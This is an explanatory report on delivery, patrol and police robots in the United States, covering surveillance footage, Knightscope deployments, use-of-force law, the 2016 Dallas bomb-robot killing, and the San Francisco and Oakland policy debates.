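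Delivery robots that get in the way are hardest on people who cannot easily step off the kerb. In September 2025 a man on a mobility scooter in West Hollywood filmed a Serve robot that kept getting in front of him until the two collided. Robots can also stop in dangerous places. In January 2026 a train in Miami destroyed a Coco robot that had stopped on the tracks, and the company blamed a hardware failure for the stop.

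There appears to be no well-documented case of a delivery robot delaying an ambulance or a fire engine. This may be because the robots are mostly off the road, and because a firefighter can often push one aside faster than a dispatcher could phone its owner. But minor obstructions may also go unrecorded. According to FindLaw, Pennsylvania can require a company to report an accident to the state and the local police within 24 hours if it causes injury, death or property damage. That requirement would not cover a robot that only forces a stretcher crew to go around it.

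### Robot footage and the Los Angeles police

The robots film as they travel, and the police can use the recordings much as they use footage from a Waymo. In February 2023 two men tried to steal a Serve robot in Hollywood. The robot left by itself, and police arrested the men, who were later convicted. According to emails obtained by 404 Media, a Serve employee sent video to an officer in March. Other emails identified the employee as the robot's remote driver. In July the company uploaded footage again, this time in response to a subpoena, with a letter stating how much the robot had cost.

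The detective on the case told 404 Media that police could not have identified the thieves without the video. Westside Today's *Serve Robotics Gave Footage to LAPD After Attempted "Bot-Napping"* (2023) reports that, after the story appeared, the police department said companies provided robot footage only when they were the victim of a crime. Serve did much the same as a shop that gives police video of a burglary. Police make broader use of Waymo's cameras, which have recorded crimes against people with no connection to the company.

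The department was describing its past practice, though, and did not promise to continue it. Serve's privacy policy allowed the company to share information with the police to protect its own property or anyone's safety, and set no retention period for video. The company said only that it routinely deleted the robots' camera feeds unless there were compelling safety or security concerns. Chris Gilliard, who studies surveillance, told 404 Media that he expected Serve to keep sharing footage and doubted that it had a policy for handling police requests to watch a particular area.

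The emails also show an unusually close relationship between Serve and the police. Serve hired a consultant who sought meetings with officers in five neighbourhoods, and it invited police to a demonstration at its headquarters. It had a practical reason to do so, because people regularly blocked or damaged its robots. In January 2023, for example, it told a sergeant that a driver had repeatedly rammed one and wedged it into a parking structure. A company that depends on the police to protect its robots may find it harder to refuse them footage later.

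### What a Knightscope K5 detects and whom it alerts

The main purpose of a patrol robot is to collect this kind of video. The best-known American model is the K5, made by the security company Knightscope. It is about five and a half feet tall, three feet wide and 400 pounds, according to a CNN report republished by KION, and it moves at about walking pace. Its cameras cover every direction, and other sensors keep it from hitting people and walls.

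*What the Watchbot Sees* describes the system that police in Huntington Park, a small city near Los Angeles, used. It had several functions:

- It compared faces and other images with police databases of wanted people and sent officers an alert when it found a match.
- It recorded signals from nearby wireless devices. Each device's network hardware has an identifying number, which could show that the same phone had come back. (Many newer phones change this number to prevent tracking.)
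- It let remote users watch the cameras live and direct the robot, for instance to issue parking violations.
- It kept its data for two weeks, during which police could view it in an app or download it.

Who receives an alert depends on the customer. A police force may have alerts sent to its officers, while a shopping centre would normally want them sent to its guards. An officer who finds a Knightscope K5 in the way therefore needs to know who runs it on that site, and the guard on duty is likely to be a better first contact than the manufacturer. In September, Knightscope (2026) published a guide to the people who work with its robots, from those who handle the first verified alert to the last person on site.

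EFF, a digital rights group, objects that the K5's friendly appearance makes constant surveillance seem normal, and asks how many communities had any say before the robots arrived. *Regulating Police Robots* (2023) warns that mobile robots with cameras and analytics will spread police surveillance, and that police decisions about where to deploy them may deepen racial inequality. The site also affects who is filmed, since a K5 in a public park films everyone who uses it, while one in a company's car park mostly films people who have business there.

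Local permit rules can restrict patrol robots on public land. In December 2017 San Francisco told an animal charity to keep its K5 patrol robot off the public pavement or face a fine of up to $1,000 a day for operating without a permit. Critics had accused the charity of using the robot to drive away homeless people.

### The emergency button in Huntington Park, 2019

Huntington Park's police began using a K5 robot in a public park in June 2019. It had an emergency button and the word "Police" on its body. When a fight broke out nearby that year, a woman ran to the robot and pressed the button several times. The robot told her to step out of the way, then continued its patrol, stopping occasionally to ask visitors to keep the park clean. Someone else had to call 911, and an ambulance took away a woman with a head injury.

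The police chief later said that the robot was still being tested and that the department had not yet connected the button to its own lines. Calls went to Knightscope instead. The button may have worked as the company had set it up, but the robot was marked "Police", and the woman could not have known that its button did not call them.

In this case a member of the public was trying to reach an officer through the machine, whereas in most encounters with driverless machines an officer is trying to reach someone else. The button was connected to the wrong place, which was worse than having no button because she spent time on it that she could have spent phoning. The department could have prevented this by covering the button until it had tested the connection.

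### New York and other cancelled deployments

New York's police department announced in April 2023 that it would use a K5 (Contreras, 2023, *NYPD to Use Knightscope Security Robot to Help Police City*). In September the robot began patrolling the Times Square subway station between midnight and 6 a.m. The city leased it for about $9 an hour, which Mayor Eric Adams pointed out was less than the minimum wage.

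The comparison was misleading because a police officer accompanied the robot, so the city was paying for both. The officer could have patrolled the station alone. The K5 also could not climb stairs, which seriously limited its use in a subway station. The department ended the trial in February 2024.

Dublin, Ohio, also had disappointing results with a K5, which it used in a parking garage. Knutsson (2026), in *Ohio robot cop retires after zero arrests*, reports that the city spent more than $67,000 on the robot, known as DubBot, and kept it for less than a year. It led to no arrests, tickets or criminal cases. At New York's hourly rate, a full year of continuous patrols would cost about $79,000.

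Arrests are a poor measure of a patrol robot's success because its main purpose is to discourage crime. A Knightscope representative told CNN that people start to think when they see a large robot marked "security" or "police". Paul Scharre, a defence researcher, argued in the same report, republished by KION, that a robot could deter people in situations that might escalate if a police officer were there. A garage with no arrests may be quiet because the robot deters crime, or it may have been quiet before the robot came. To find out, a city would need to compare crime before and after the robot's arrival, and preferably also compare the garage with a similar one that had no robot.

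Many customers seem to have been unconvinced by security robots. An investigation by Proof News, published with 404 Media, found at least 21 deployments in the United States since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. Knightscope had both won and lost the most contracts. The investigation probably missed robots on private sites that got no news coverage. According to EFF, Knightscope alone had about 100 robots at work in February 2020.

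In November 2026, Knightscope executives discussed plans to introduce a new model, the K7, and to combine robots with traditional guards, according to *Knightscope Details K7 Rollout Plans, Security Integration Challenges* (Bosch, 2026). Combining robots with guards is a more modest proposal than replacing guards, and it would help with the problem in Huntington Park, since a nearby guard can respond when a robot cannot. Some police forces have turned to four-legged robots that can climb stairs.

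### Comparison with driverless cars

Delivery and patrol robots can do much less damage than a car because they are lighter and slower. A moving object's kinetic energy is ½*mv*², where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the energy.

| Machine | Weight | Speed | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knightscope K5 | 400 pounds | 3 miles per hour | About 0.2 kilojoules |
| Heaviest delivery robot allowed in Pennsylvania, on the pavement | 550 pounds | 12 miles per hour | About 3.6 kilojoules |
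| The same robot on a road | 550 pounds | 25 miles per hour | About 16 kilojoules |
| Waymo Jaguar | About 4,900 pounds | 25 miles per hour | About 140 kilojoules |

On a city street, the car has nearly 40 times as much kinetic energy as Pennsylvania's heaviest robot moving at its top pavement speed. But that robot has about 12 times as much as an adult jogging at 6 miles per hour, and it shares the pavement with unprotected people. Even a K5 can hurt someone. One knocked down a toddler at a California shopping centre in 2016.

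Weight also affects how officers can move a stopped robot. Two people can lift a small delivery robot off a crossing. They could probably push a 400-pound K5 if its wheels turned freely, but they should not try to lift it. A loaded robot near Pennsylvania's weight limit would be even harder to move.

| | Driverless car in California | Delivery robot | Patrol robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Telephone line and voice device, each with a 30-second limit | Telephone number on the robot in Pennsylvania; operator's identity in Virginia | Usually the site's guards or the police force that leases it |
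| Quickest way to stop it | Signal to it, then open a door once it has stopped | Stand in front of it | Stand in front of it |
| Moving it without the company | Usually a tow truck | Lift it if it is light enough, or push it | Push it if the wheels turn |

The weaker duties on robot companies are partly justified, since a delivery robot rarely blocks an ambulance, even when the company doesn't answer a call about it. They make less sense for robots that travel on roads or cross railway tracks, where a stopped robot can endanger others or be damaged before anyone arrives. Companies whose staff already monitor their robots could meet a time limit for answering the police at little extra cost. States could set such a limit for any robot too heavy for two people to lift.

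## Police robots and the use of force

Police send remote-controlled robots into places that may be too dangerous for people. There, the suspect faces a machine controlled by a police officer who is out of sight.

A suspect cannot reason with a police robot, though he can talk to the officer operating it if it has a loudspeaker and a microphone. He cannot see who is deciding what happens to him, and the officer sees only what the cameras show. The officer is also in little or no danger from him, which matters legally because American law mostly justifies police force by the danger to officers or other people.

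### The constitutional tests

Shooting a suspect counts as a seizure under the Fourth Amendment, so it has to be reasonable. The Supreme Court set the rule on deadly force in *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), after a Memphis officer killed Edward Garner, a 15-year-old burglary suspect who was climbing a fence to escape and appeared to be unarmed. Police may use deadly force to stop a fleeing suspect only if they have probable cause to believe that he threatens the officer or someone else with death or serious injury, and they should warn him first where feasible.

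In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the US Supreme Court applied a standard of "objective reasonableness" to all force in arrests and stops. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, had hurried out of a shop because the queue for orange juice was too long. An officer found this suspicious, and police injured Graham while holding him. The Court told judges to consider how serious the suspected crime was, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat, and whether he was resisting or fleeing. Judges must take the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight, and allow for the "split-second judgments" officers often have to make.

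Danger therefore both justifies force and excuses mistakes in these tests. An officer who shoots a man holding a phone may have acted lawfully if a reasonable officer would have taken the phone for a gun. Joh's *Policing Police Robots* (2016) argues that the standard assumes an officer who fears for his or her life, and asks whether the law should limit force by robots more strictly because they feel no fear. The same question arises for a person steering a robot from a van down the street, who may be tense but is not in immediate danger.

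An armed robot could still lawfully kill a gunman who is about to shoot a hostage, because *Garner* also covers threats to other people. But if the gunman threatens only the robot, the usual justification does not apply. Joh reasons that the law values life over property, so a robot that counts as property should not be allowed to defend itself against a human attacker. She leaves open whether it could use proportionate, non-lethal force with a human's approval.

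In *Regulating Police Robots*, Max Isaacs, Barry Friedman and Farhang Heydari suggest that rules restraining police, such as the need for a warrant to search a home, should generally apply to robots too, because the harm to the resident is the same. But they don't think robots should automatically get the extra freedom that police are given because their work is dangerous. For example, an officer may pat down a suspect for weapons to avoid being stabbed, but a robot doesn't need that protection.

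In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court held that judges must consider all the circumstances of a shooting, including what led up to it, not only the moment of the threat. A judge reviewing a killing by robot could therefore ask why officers who were safe behind cover did not wait.

The victim's family might still get no damages. Under a doctrine called qualified immunity, officers are not liable unless they violated a "clearly established" right, which in practice often means that a court has already ruled on nearly identical facts. Isaacs and his co-authors describe a case in which police released a dog on a man who was sitting with his arms raised. An earlier ruling against releasing a dog on a man who was lying down did not help him. Few courts have ruled on police robots.

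### Dallas, July 2016

On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist, opened fire on police during a protest in downtown Dallas against police shootings of Black men. He killed four Dallas officers and one from DART, the regional transit agency, and wounded several more. Officers cornered him in an El Centro College building, where police commanders agreed to use a robot, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *No charges against Dallas police for killing July 7 ambush sniper*.

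The robot was a Remotec F-5, built for bomb disposal. Police attached a pound of C4 plastic explosive to it, drove it close to Johnson and set off the charge, killing him. It was the first time US police had deliberately killed someone with a robot. David Brown, then the police chief, said afterwards that negotiations had failed and that police "saw no other option but to use our bomb robot", KFYO reported.

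On 31 January 2018, after a legal review of almost 19 months, the district attorney's office announced that a grand jury had declined to charge the Dallas officers. The prosecutor said every police shooting there must go before a grand jury, according to CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*, so the referral did not suggest that she suspected a crime. Officials withheld the ballistic reports and the transcripts of the negotiations, according to KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018).

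The grand jury's decision is a weak precedent because grand juries meet in secret, give no reasons and decide only whether the evidence supports a criminal charge, not whether a killing was reasonable under the Fourth Amendment. No court appears to have ruled on that question in Johnson's case.

A court would probably have sided with the police. Johnson had just murdered five people, was still armed and had not surrendered. Brown said Johnson had also told negotiators that he had planted bombs. He had not, but police could not dismiss the threat that night. The best argument against the killing is that Johnson was cornered, so the people in most danger were those who would have had to approach him. With the robot, nobody had to. Police could have kept waiting, or sent the robot in with tear gas.

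The answer depends on how likely Johnson was to break out or shoot someone from where he was. The withheld transcripts might help settle that. They might also show whether anyone warned him or told him how to surrender to a machine.

Two months later, sheriff's deputies in Los Angeles County used a robot to take a gun away from a barricaded suspect. Johnson was probably more dangerous, and the same method might have failed with him. But the case shows that a robot can end a stand-off without killing anyone. Dallas improvised, and a department that plans for such a stand-off is more likely to have the right equipment when it needs it. Joh told HuffPost at the time that the law on police force assumes "human decision-making about immediate human threats" (quoted in Stanford CIS's *Dallas Police’s ‘Bomb Robot’ Raises Sticky Questions*).

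### California's public approval rule

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 481* (2021) bars a local police force from buying, borrowing or using "military equipment" until its governing body, usually a city council or county board, has adopted a written policy for it at a public meeting. The California Department of Justice's *Guidance for Preparing Assembly Bill 481 “Military Equipment” Use Policies* (2024) explains that the equipment need not come from the military or resemble anything soldiers use. The list of covered equipment begins with remotely piloted ground vehicles and drones, so a small camera robot needs approval just as an armoured truck does.

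The police must publish the proposed policy at least 30 days before a public hearing. The governing body may approve it only if it finds that:

- no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe;
- the policy will protect the public's welfare, safety and civil rights;
- any purchase is reasonably cost-effective;
- police complied with the policy in the past, or have corrected any breach.

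Each year the police must then report how they used the equipment, what it cost and what complaints they received. They must also hold a public meeting, and the governing body votes on whether to renew its approval.

Under the Act, a council can approve armed robots. But police need fresh approval to use existing equipment "for a purpose, in a manner, or by a person not previously approved", and the Act has no exception for emergencies. A California force that strapped explosives to a bomb disposal robot during a stand-off would therefore break the law unless its policy already allowed this. The Act sets no penalty of its own, so the main sanction would be a political one or a court order.

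California's Assembly Bill 481 has two gaps. State agencies such as the Highway Patrol must publish a policy on military equipment but do not need an elected body to approve it. A robot that patrols by itself may not count as "remotely piloted" equipment under the law. An armed robot would still be covered, because the law separately lists "weaponized" vehicles of any kind. LAPD's *Assembly Bill 481* notes that a 2024 amendment changed the definition of military equipment, but San Francisco's police still listed remotely piloted vehicles as military equipment in January 2026.

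### San Francisco's vote and its reversal

San Francisco's police had owned robots for years without a rule on whether the robots could be used to hurt people, until the new Act required the city to write one. The department had 17 robots, 12 of them working, ranging from a camera robot that an officer can throw through a window to heavy machines with arms. Mission Local (2022) reported that one was the same model that Dallas police had used. KQED reported that none had delivered an explosive.

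| Stage in 2022 | Rule on robots and force |
|---|---|
| First police draft | None |
| Supervisor Aaron Peskin's addition | "Robots shall not be used as a Use of Force against any person" |
| Police revision | Deadly force allowed if lives are at imminent risk and the risk "outweigh[s] any other force option" |
| Board vote, 29 November | As above, but only after officers have tried or evaluated alternatives, and with a senior officer's approval |
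| Board vote, 6 December | No deadly force |

The police revision was badly worded because it compared a risk with an option. Peskin accepted it in committee because the department had persuaded him that deadly force might sometimes be the only choice. His later amendment was clearer and named the chief, the assistant chief and the deputy chief of special operations as the people who could authorise a killing. But EFF pointed out that officers could satisfy the amendment by evaluating alternatives without trying them. Supervisor Hillary Ronen proposed requiring officers to try them, but the board refused and then approved the policy by 8 votes to 3.

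In *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), the San Francisco Police Department said it had no plans to fit robots with guns. In an extreme case, however, a robot might carry an explosive charge to break into a building and "incapacitate or disorient" a violent person inside. The department classed such a charge as an intermediate level of force that could still kill. This classification is optimistic for an explosion near a person, and it shows why the label "deadly force" can be disputed.

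The department's examples did not help its case. Police said a robot would have been useful in the 2017 Las Vegas massacre, when a gunman fired from a hotel room. Supervisor Dean Preston replied that setting off a bomb in a hotel was probably a bad idea. Police also mentioned suicide bombers, but the robot's charge might detonate a bomber's own explosives. The best case for the policy was a lone, barricaded gunman, as in Dallas, a much narrower use than the debate suggested.

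A week of protests followed. Supervisor Gordon Mar, who had voted for the policy, said he had grown "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent it would set for other cities, according to POLICE Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022). On 6 December the board voted unanimously to ban robots from using deadly force for the time being and sent the question back to committee, Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots patrol* (2022) reported. The policy took effect on 22 January 2023.

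The ban still stands in the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy*: "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option." The policy lets trained operators use robots for arrests, warrants, critical incidents and suspicious packages. Peskin's original sentence would have banned all force against people, but the current wording does not rule out using a robot to pepper-spray someone or knock them down. The board would have to restore his sentence to get the broader ban.

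San Francisco police used throwable robots seven times in 2025, mostly to find suspects during risky searches, and used their other robots only in training, according to the department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The report recorded no injuries or complaints from these uses. On 30 June 2026, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors voted 11 to 0 to let police keep using the equipment (*Law Enforcement Equipment Use Policy*, 2026).

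### Oakland's shotgun attachment

In Oakland, the argument was about a tool the police already had. Bomb squads open suspicious packages with a "PAN disruptor", a steel tube on a robot that uses a blank shotgun shell to fire a jet of water. At a 2022 meeting about the city's robot policy, somebody asked what would happen if the shell were live. "You'd be getting a shotgun round," an officer replied (The Intercept, 2022). He said the department did not plan to do this, then raised the possibility of a gunman barricaded in a house.

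The Oakland Police Commission, a civilian body, put off its vote on 16 September because the policy needed changes, according to its *Special Meeting Minutes* (2022). In October the police withdrew the wording that would have allowed robots to kill and settled for pepper spray, but said they hoped to pursue the lethal option later.

Oakland therefore distinguished between lethal and non-lethal force, as San Francisco did two months later. The Oakland Police Department's general force policy may also restrict a robot more than the Constitution does. It treats *Graham* as a "floor" and requires all force to be necessary and proportionate as well as reasonable. An operator in no danger would find it harder to show that force was necessary. The state Act lets police ask for broader authority each year, so the 2022 decision may not be permanent.

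### Robot dogs in New York and elsewhere

New York's police leased Spot, an unarmed four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, and called it Digidog. Two early deployments, in a Bronx neighbourhood and at a Manhattan housing project, drew so much criticism that the department ended the lease in 2021. Mayor Eric Adams brought the robot dogs back in April 2023. Isaacs and his colleagues report that the department paid for the new robots with money from seized property, so the City Council never had to vote on them.

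People objected to Digidog partly because of surveillance and partly because of its shape. *Regulating Police Robots* notes that police dogs have a long and ugly history in some Black communities, from slave hunts to the attacks on civil rights marchers in Birmingham, Alabama. A robot on tracks with the same cameras might have drawn less anger. But four legs are useful on stairs, and a city that gives them up because of how they look may have to send an officer up instead.

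The Los Angeles City Council had to vote in 2023 on whether police could accept a robot dog as a gift, because California's Act covers donations. It approved the donation by 8 votes to 4 after a long public argument. The outcome was similar to New York's, but in Los Angeles elected members took responsibility for it.

San Francisco's police wanted a robot dog too, according to 48 Hills' *Cops used robots for search warrants, and now want a robot dog* (2024). The department has apparently not bought one, since its January 2026 report still lists 17 robots and no plan to buy new ones unless the current ones break.

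Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers have voluntarily pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots and to check how customers plan to use them. Another company, Ghost Robotics, has demonstrated a robot with a gun.

Few state laws govern the use of force by police robots. In 2023 legislators in New York proposed banning it, a California bill would have required local approval for armed robots, and a Rhode Island bill would have barred police from using robots in most situations. None of these appears to have become law. California's bill would have added little to the 2021 Act, which already requires police to seek approval for weaponised vehicles. The rules for drones are stricter, because federal law prohibits arming them without special permission, and seven states had their own rules on armed drones by 2023.

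### Axon's Taser drone

In June 2022, days after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a drone that would carry a Taser, the company's electric stun weapon. Axon proposed stationing drones in schools and other places so that a remote operator could stop a gunman before police arrived. Its ethics board had already advised against even a limited trial with police. Nine of the board's 12 members resigned over the announcement, and the company paused the project.

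The board objected to the state of American policing as much as to the machine, citing weak oversight and legal doctrines that shield officers from liability. Friedman, who co-wrote *Regulating Police Robots*, was among those who resigned, so the paper is partly a participant's account. It reports that Axon had still not ruled out the idea in 2023. The company had also bought a firm whose indoor drones can carry a "sound distraction system" that emits five blasts of 165 decibels. A handgun shot measures about 140 decibels, and because the scale is logarithmic, each blast has roughly 300 times the sound intensity of a shot.

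No US police force is known to have put a Taser drone into service. There are also serious practical doubts about the idea, because Tasers often fail against thick clothing. A drone would also have to get close, hold its aim indoors and distinguish a gunman from a teacher who has picked up his gun. But the proposal had one strength, since it would have replaced a bullet with something much less likely to kill.

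### The case for armed robots, and the replies

Supporters of armed robots argue that they could prevent rushed shootings. An officer who meets a man with a dark object in his hand may have less than a second to decide whether to shoot, and could die if he holds fire and the object is a gun. A robot's operator can wait, if necessary until the man fires, because he is risking a machine instead of his own life. In Chula Vista, California, where police send drones to emergency calls, a drone operator saw that a man reported to be waving a gun was holding a lighter, so the officers on their way knew that he was unarmed.

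Neither the drone in Chula Vista nor the throwable robots in San Francisco carried a weapon. An unarmed robot's camera already gives officers distance, time and a better view. A weapon adds only the ability to end the confrontation from a distance. That ability is valuable when waiting would lead to deaths, for example if a barricaded gunman is still shooting at people in the street, but it matters much less once he is contained. The case for armed robots is therefore good in a small number of emergencies, but officer safety is a weak general argument for them.

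A more modest proposal is to let robots use weaker weapons, such as Tasers. These work only at short range, so an officer facing an armed suspect often cannot risk using one, but a robot could. Joh warns that the line between lethal and non-lethal weapons is less clear than it looks, because at least 48 people died in 2015 in incidents in which police used Tasers. The Tasers may not have caused all of these deaths, but a city that authorises "non-lethal" robots should expect some deaths.

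Opponents fear that robots will make force easier to use and therefore more common. The ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco’s Killer Robot Debate* argues that robots let officers kill "impersonally and at a distance". It adds that San Francisco's police were 9.7 times as likely to kill Black people as white people between 2013 and 2021, and that robots would make this disparity worse. The disparity is a strong reason for caution about any new weapon. It is less certain that robots would worsen it, since a rule that only three senior officers can approve a killing might reduce it instead.

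Evidence from war is mixed. Isaacs and his co-authors quote a military drone pilot who compared his job to a video game, and they worry that when several people watch and decide together, none feels responsible. They also concede that a group in a calm room may make better decisions than one frightened officer, and they call for more research. The one killing in Dallas is too little evidence to settle the question, particularly because the police there had good reason to be angry as well as afraid.

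A more concrete problem is that a robot's operator has a narrow view, hears muffled sound and cannot tell what is happening behind the camera. A raised hand may be out of view. Mission Local cites ACLU advice that these limits make police more likely to use force wrongly or against the wrong person. They also undermine part of the case in favour, because waiting helps only if the operator can see what he is waiting for. Malfunctions and hacking add to the risk, and both are more dangerous when the robot carries a bomb.

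EFF mainly worries that police will use equipment meant for extreme cases in ordinary ones. San Francisco's rejected policy would have allowed police to bring robots to any arrest or search with a warrant, though it restricted killing with them much more tightly. Killings by police robots have not become common since Dallas, but the use of robots for lesser force has increased slightly. In September 2024, sheriff's officers in Lubbock, Texas, used a robot against an armed man who had barricaded himself in a motel room. Video shows the robot delivering tear gas and then driving onto the man as he crawled out, pinning him down. He survived, and an officer approaching him instead might have shot him. But a heavy robot on top of a person can kill, and few use-of-force policies mention that risk.

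Joh doubted in 2016 that any ban on armed police robots would last. She predicted that police would refuse to go without them once criminals used them. Isaacs and his co-authors reply that this argument makes sense only if a police robot's weapon could disable another robot, and that such a weapon is different from one designed to kill people. They accept that the argument may still persuade the public after a shocking crime, and prefer to have strict rules in place before then.

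Their proposed rules would require strong efforts to de-escalate, because the operator is safe. A supervisor would have to unlock the weapon each time, and an independent body would publish a review of every use. Legislators might also limit robotic force to cases where it replaces a deadlier kind. This last condition is the most useful, since it would permit a Taser in place of a rifle but not a bomb when police could wait. In *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police*, Joh (2019) gives another reason for tighter rules, which is that courts defer to officers partly because they credit officers with special skills that automation may erode.

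Joh would set national standards by giving federal money for robots only to departments that have adopted rules on deadly force. Small departments with one robot and no lawyer would benefit most. Without such standards, whether police may use a robot to kill someone depends on the city.

### Remote control and autonomous targeting

In everything described so far, a person chooses the target and triggers the weapon. Headlines about "killer robots" in San Francisco obscured this. An autonomous weapon would select a person and use force without a human deciding to target that person, which raises much harder questions about error and blame.

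Some police robots fall between remote control and full autonomy. A robot may avoid obstacles by itself while an officer steers, or find its own way to a place the officer has picked. The Chinese AnBot, as Joh describes it, patrols independently but uses its electric shock tool only when a remote operator commands it. Because a robot could move with a high degree of autonomy but have none in using force, a rule should address the two separately.

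| Rule or proposal | Force by remote control | Force without a human decision |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's policy | Bans deadly force | Not mentioned, but the ban on deadly force covers it |
| California's Assembly Bill 481 | Allowed if the governing body approves it | Not mentioned; an armed vehicle still needs approval |
| Federal law on drones | Bans weapons without special permission | The same |
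| *Regulating Police Robots* | Rarely, under much stricter rules than for officers | Never |
| Joh in 2016 | Needs rules on how heavily to arm robots | Ban until policies exist on control, security and accountability |

The existing rules thus hardly deal with autonomous targeting specifically. San Francisco's policy covers it only because it bans all deadly force by robots. A city that copied the November 2022 version would have had to rely on the requirement that a senior officer approve, which might not be enough. Joh points out that human approval means little if the person cannot tell how the software reached its recommendation. An officer with ten seconds to accept or reject a computer's assessment that a man is armed will usually accept it.

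A city could close the gap with a one-sentence rule requiring a trained officer to identify the person and decide on each use of force. Police wouldn't have to change anything today, since their robots already work that way.

### When an officer may damage a machine

Officers may also need to use force on someone else's machine. Suppose an empty robotaxi is creeping towards an injured person in the road, it has not responded to an officer's signals, and nobody answers the company's hotline. *Garner* and *Graham* limit the use of force against people, so they do not restrict what the officer may do to an empty car. But the Fourth Amendment also protects "effects", meaning personal property, so the car's owner has rights.

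The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984) that police seize property when they meaningfully interfere with someone's possession of it. Destroying a machine does that, and so does disabling one for more than a moment. Joh applies this rule to a police robot that permanently disables a civilian robot, but it applies equally when a human officer does the damage. The seizure is lawful if it is reasonable, which depends on how the damage compares with the danger and the alternatives.

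The closest established cases concern dogs. Federal appeals courts treat a family dog as property and its killing by police as a seizure, and they ask whether the dog posed an imminent threat. A machine should be an easier case, because it feels nothing and money can usually replace it. On that reasoning, results would probably look like this:

| Situation | Is damage likely to be reasonable? |
|---|---|
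| An empty robotaxi moves towards an injured person | Yes, if nothing gentler would stop it in time |
| A robotaxi blocks a fire station and its company is on the phone | Only if waiting or pushing the car would delay an urgent call |
| A delivery robot blocks a pavement | No, because an officer can push it aside |
| A patrol robot has filmed a crime | No, because police can ask for the video or get a warrant |

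San Francisco firefighters almost certainly acted lawfully when they broke a Cruise car's window in 2023 to keep it off their hoses, and the owner may not be able to recover the cost. In *Baker v. City of McKinney* (2023), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution did not require a Texas city to pay for a house that police had wrecked in an emergency to prevent imminent harm. State law can still entitle owners to compensation.

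The legal position changes if a robotaxi has a passenger. If an officer fires at the car and hits her, a court is likely to ask whether the shooting was reasonable towards someone who had done nothing wrong. Bullets also rarely stop a moving car, which is why many police forces already restrict shooting at one. A driverless car has no driver to disable, its computers are out of sight, and a damaged battery can catch fire. An officer would do better to block the car with another vehicle, as the Highway Patrol did on Interstate 280.

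An armed machine under remote control is a different problem because someone is using it as a weapon. Officers could destroy it at once to protect people nearby. Under *Garner*, they could also use deadly force against its operator if they found him and nothing else would stop him from killing someone. His distance from the victim would not matter, just as killing a suspect with a police robot is deadly force however far away the officer controlling it is.

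### The robot dog in Barnstable

In March 2024, an armed man barricaded himself in a house in Barnstable, Massachusetts, and the state police bomb squad sent in a Spot robot called Roscoe. The robot found him in the basement. He knocked it over, and after it got back up he shot it three times, which cut off its connection. Police then used tear gas and arrested him. Boston Dynamics said that nobody had shot one of its Spot robots before.

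The state police said that the robot had made it unnecessary to send officers in at that stage and might have prevented an exchange of gunfire. This is plausible, because an officer coming down those stairs would have been entitled to shoot back, and either the officer or the man might have died. Roscoe was unarmed, so no gunfight followed, and police learned from the shots where the man was and that he was willing to fire. The case is good evidence for sending robots in first, but not for arming them.

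The Roscoe case also illustrates why shooting a robot should not by itself justify deadly force. The man committed a crime by damaging expensive public property, but he threatened nobody's life by firing at the robot while everyone else was out of reach. His shots might show that he would also shoot at people, and officers could take that into account if they had to go in.

### A gap in force policies

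Police use-of-force policies commonly have separate rules for people, dangerous animals and moving vehicles. No published US policy appears to have a section on a dangerous machine that does not respond to orders. An officer facing one has to combine the rule on vehicles, which assumes a driver, with general law on property damage, which few officers study.

The rule on animals is a better model. Officers may usually shoot a dog that is about to attack someone, but are expected to use gentler methods when there is time. A similar rule for machines could let officers damage one to prevent death or serious injury, or to clear the way for an urgent emergency call. They should first check for passengers and, if time allows, try to contact the company. They should use a firearm only against a machine that is being used as a weapon. Officers should also record what the machine was doing, because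 the best evidence will be in the company's logs.

Such a rule would mostly keep first responders from hesitating. A firefighter or police officer who is unsure whether she may smash a sensor worth thousands of dollars could miss the few seconds when smashing it would have helped.
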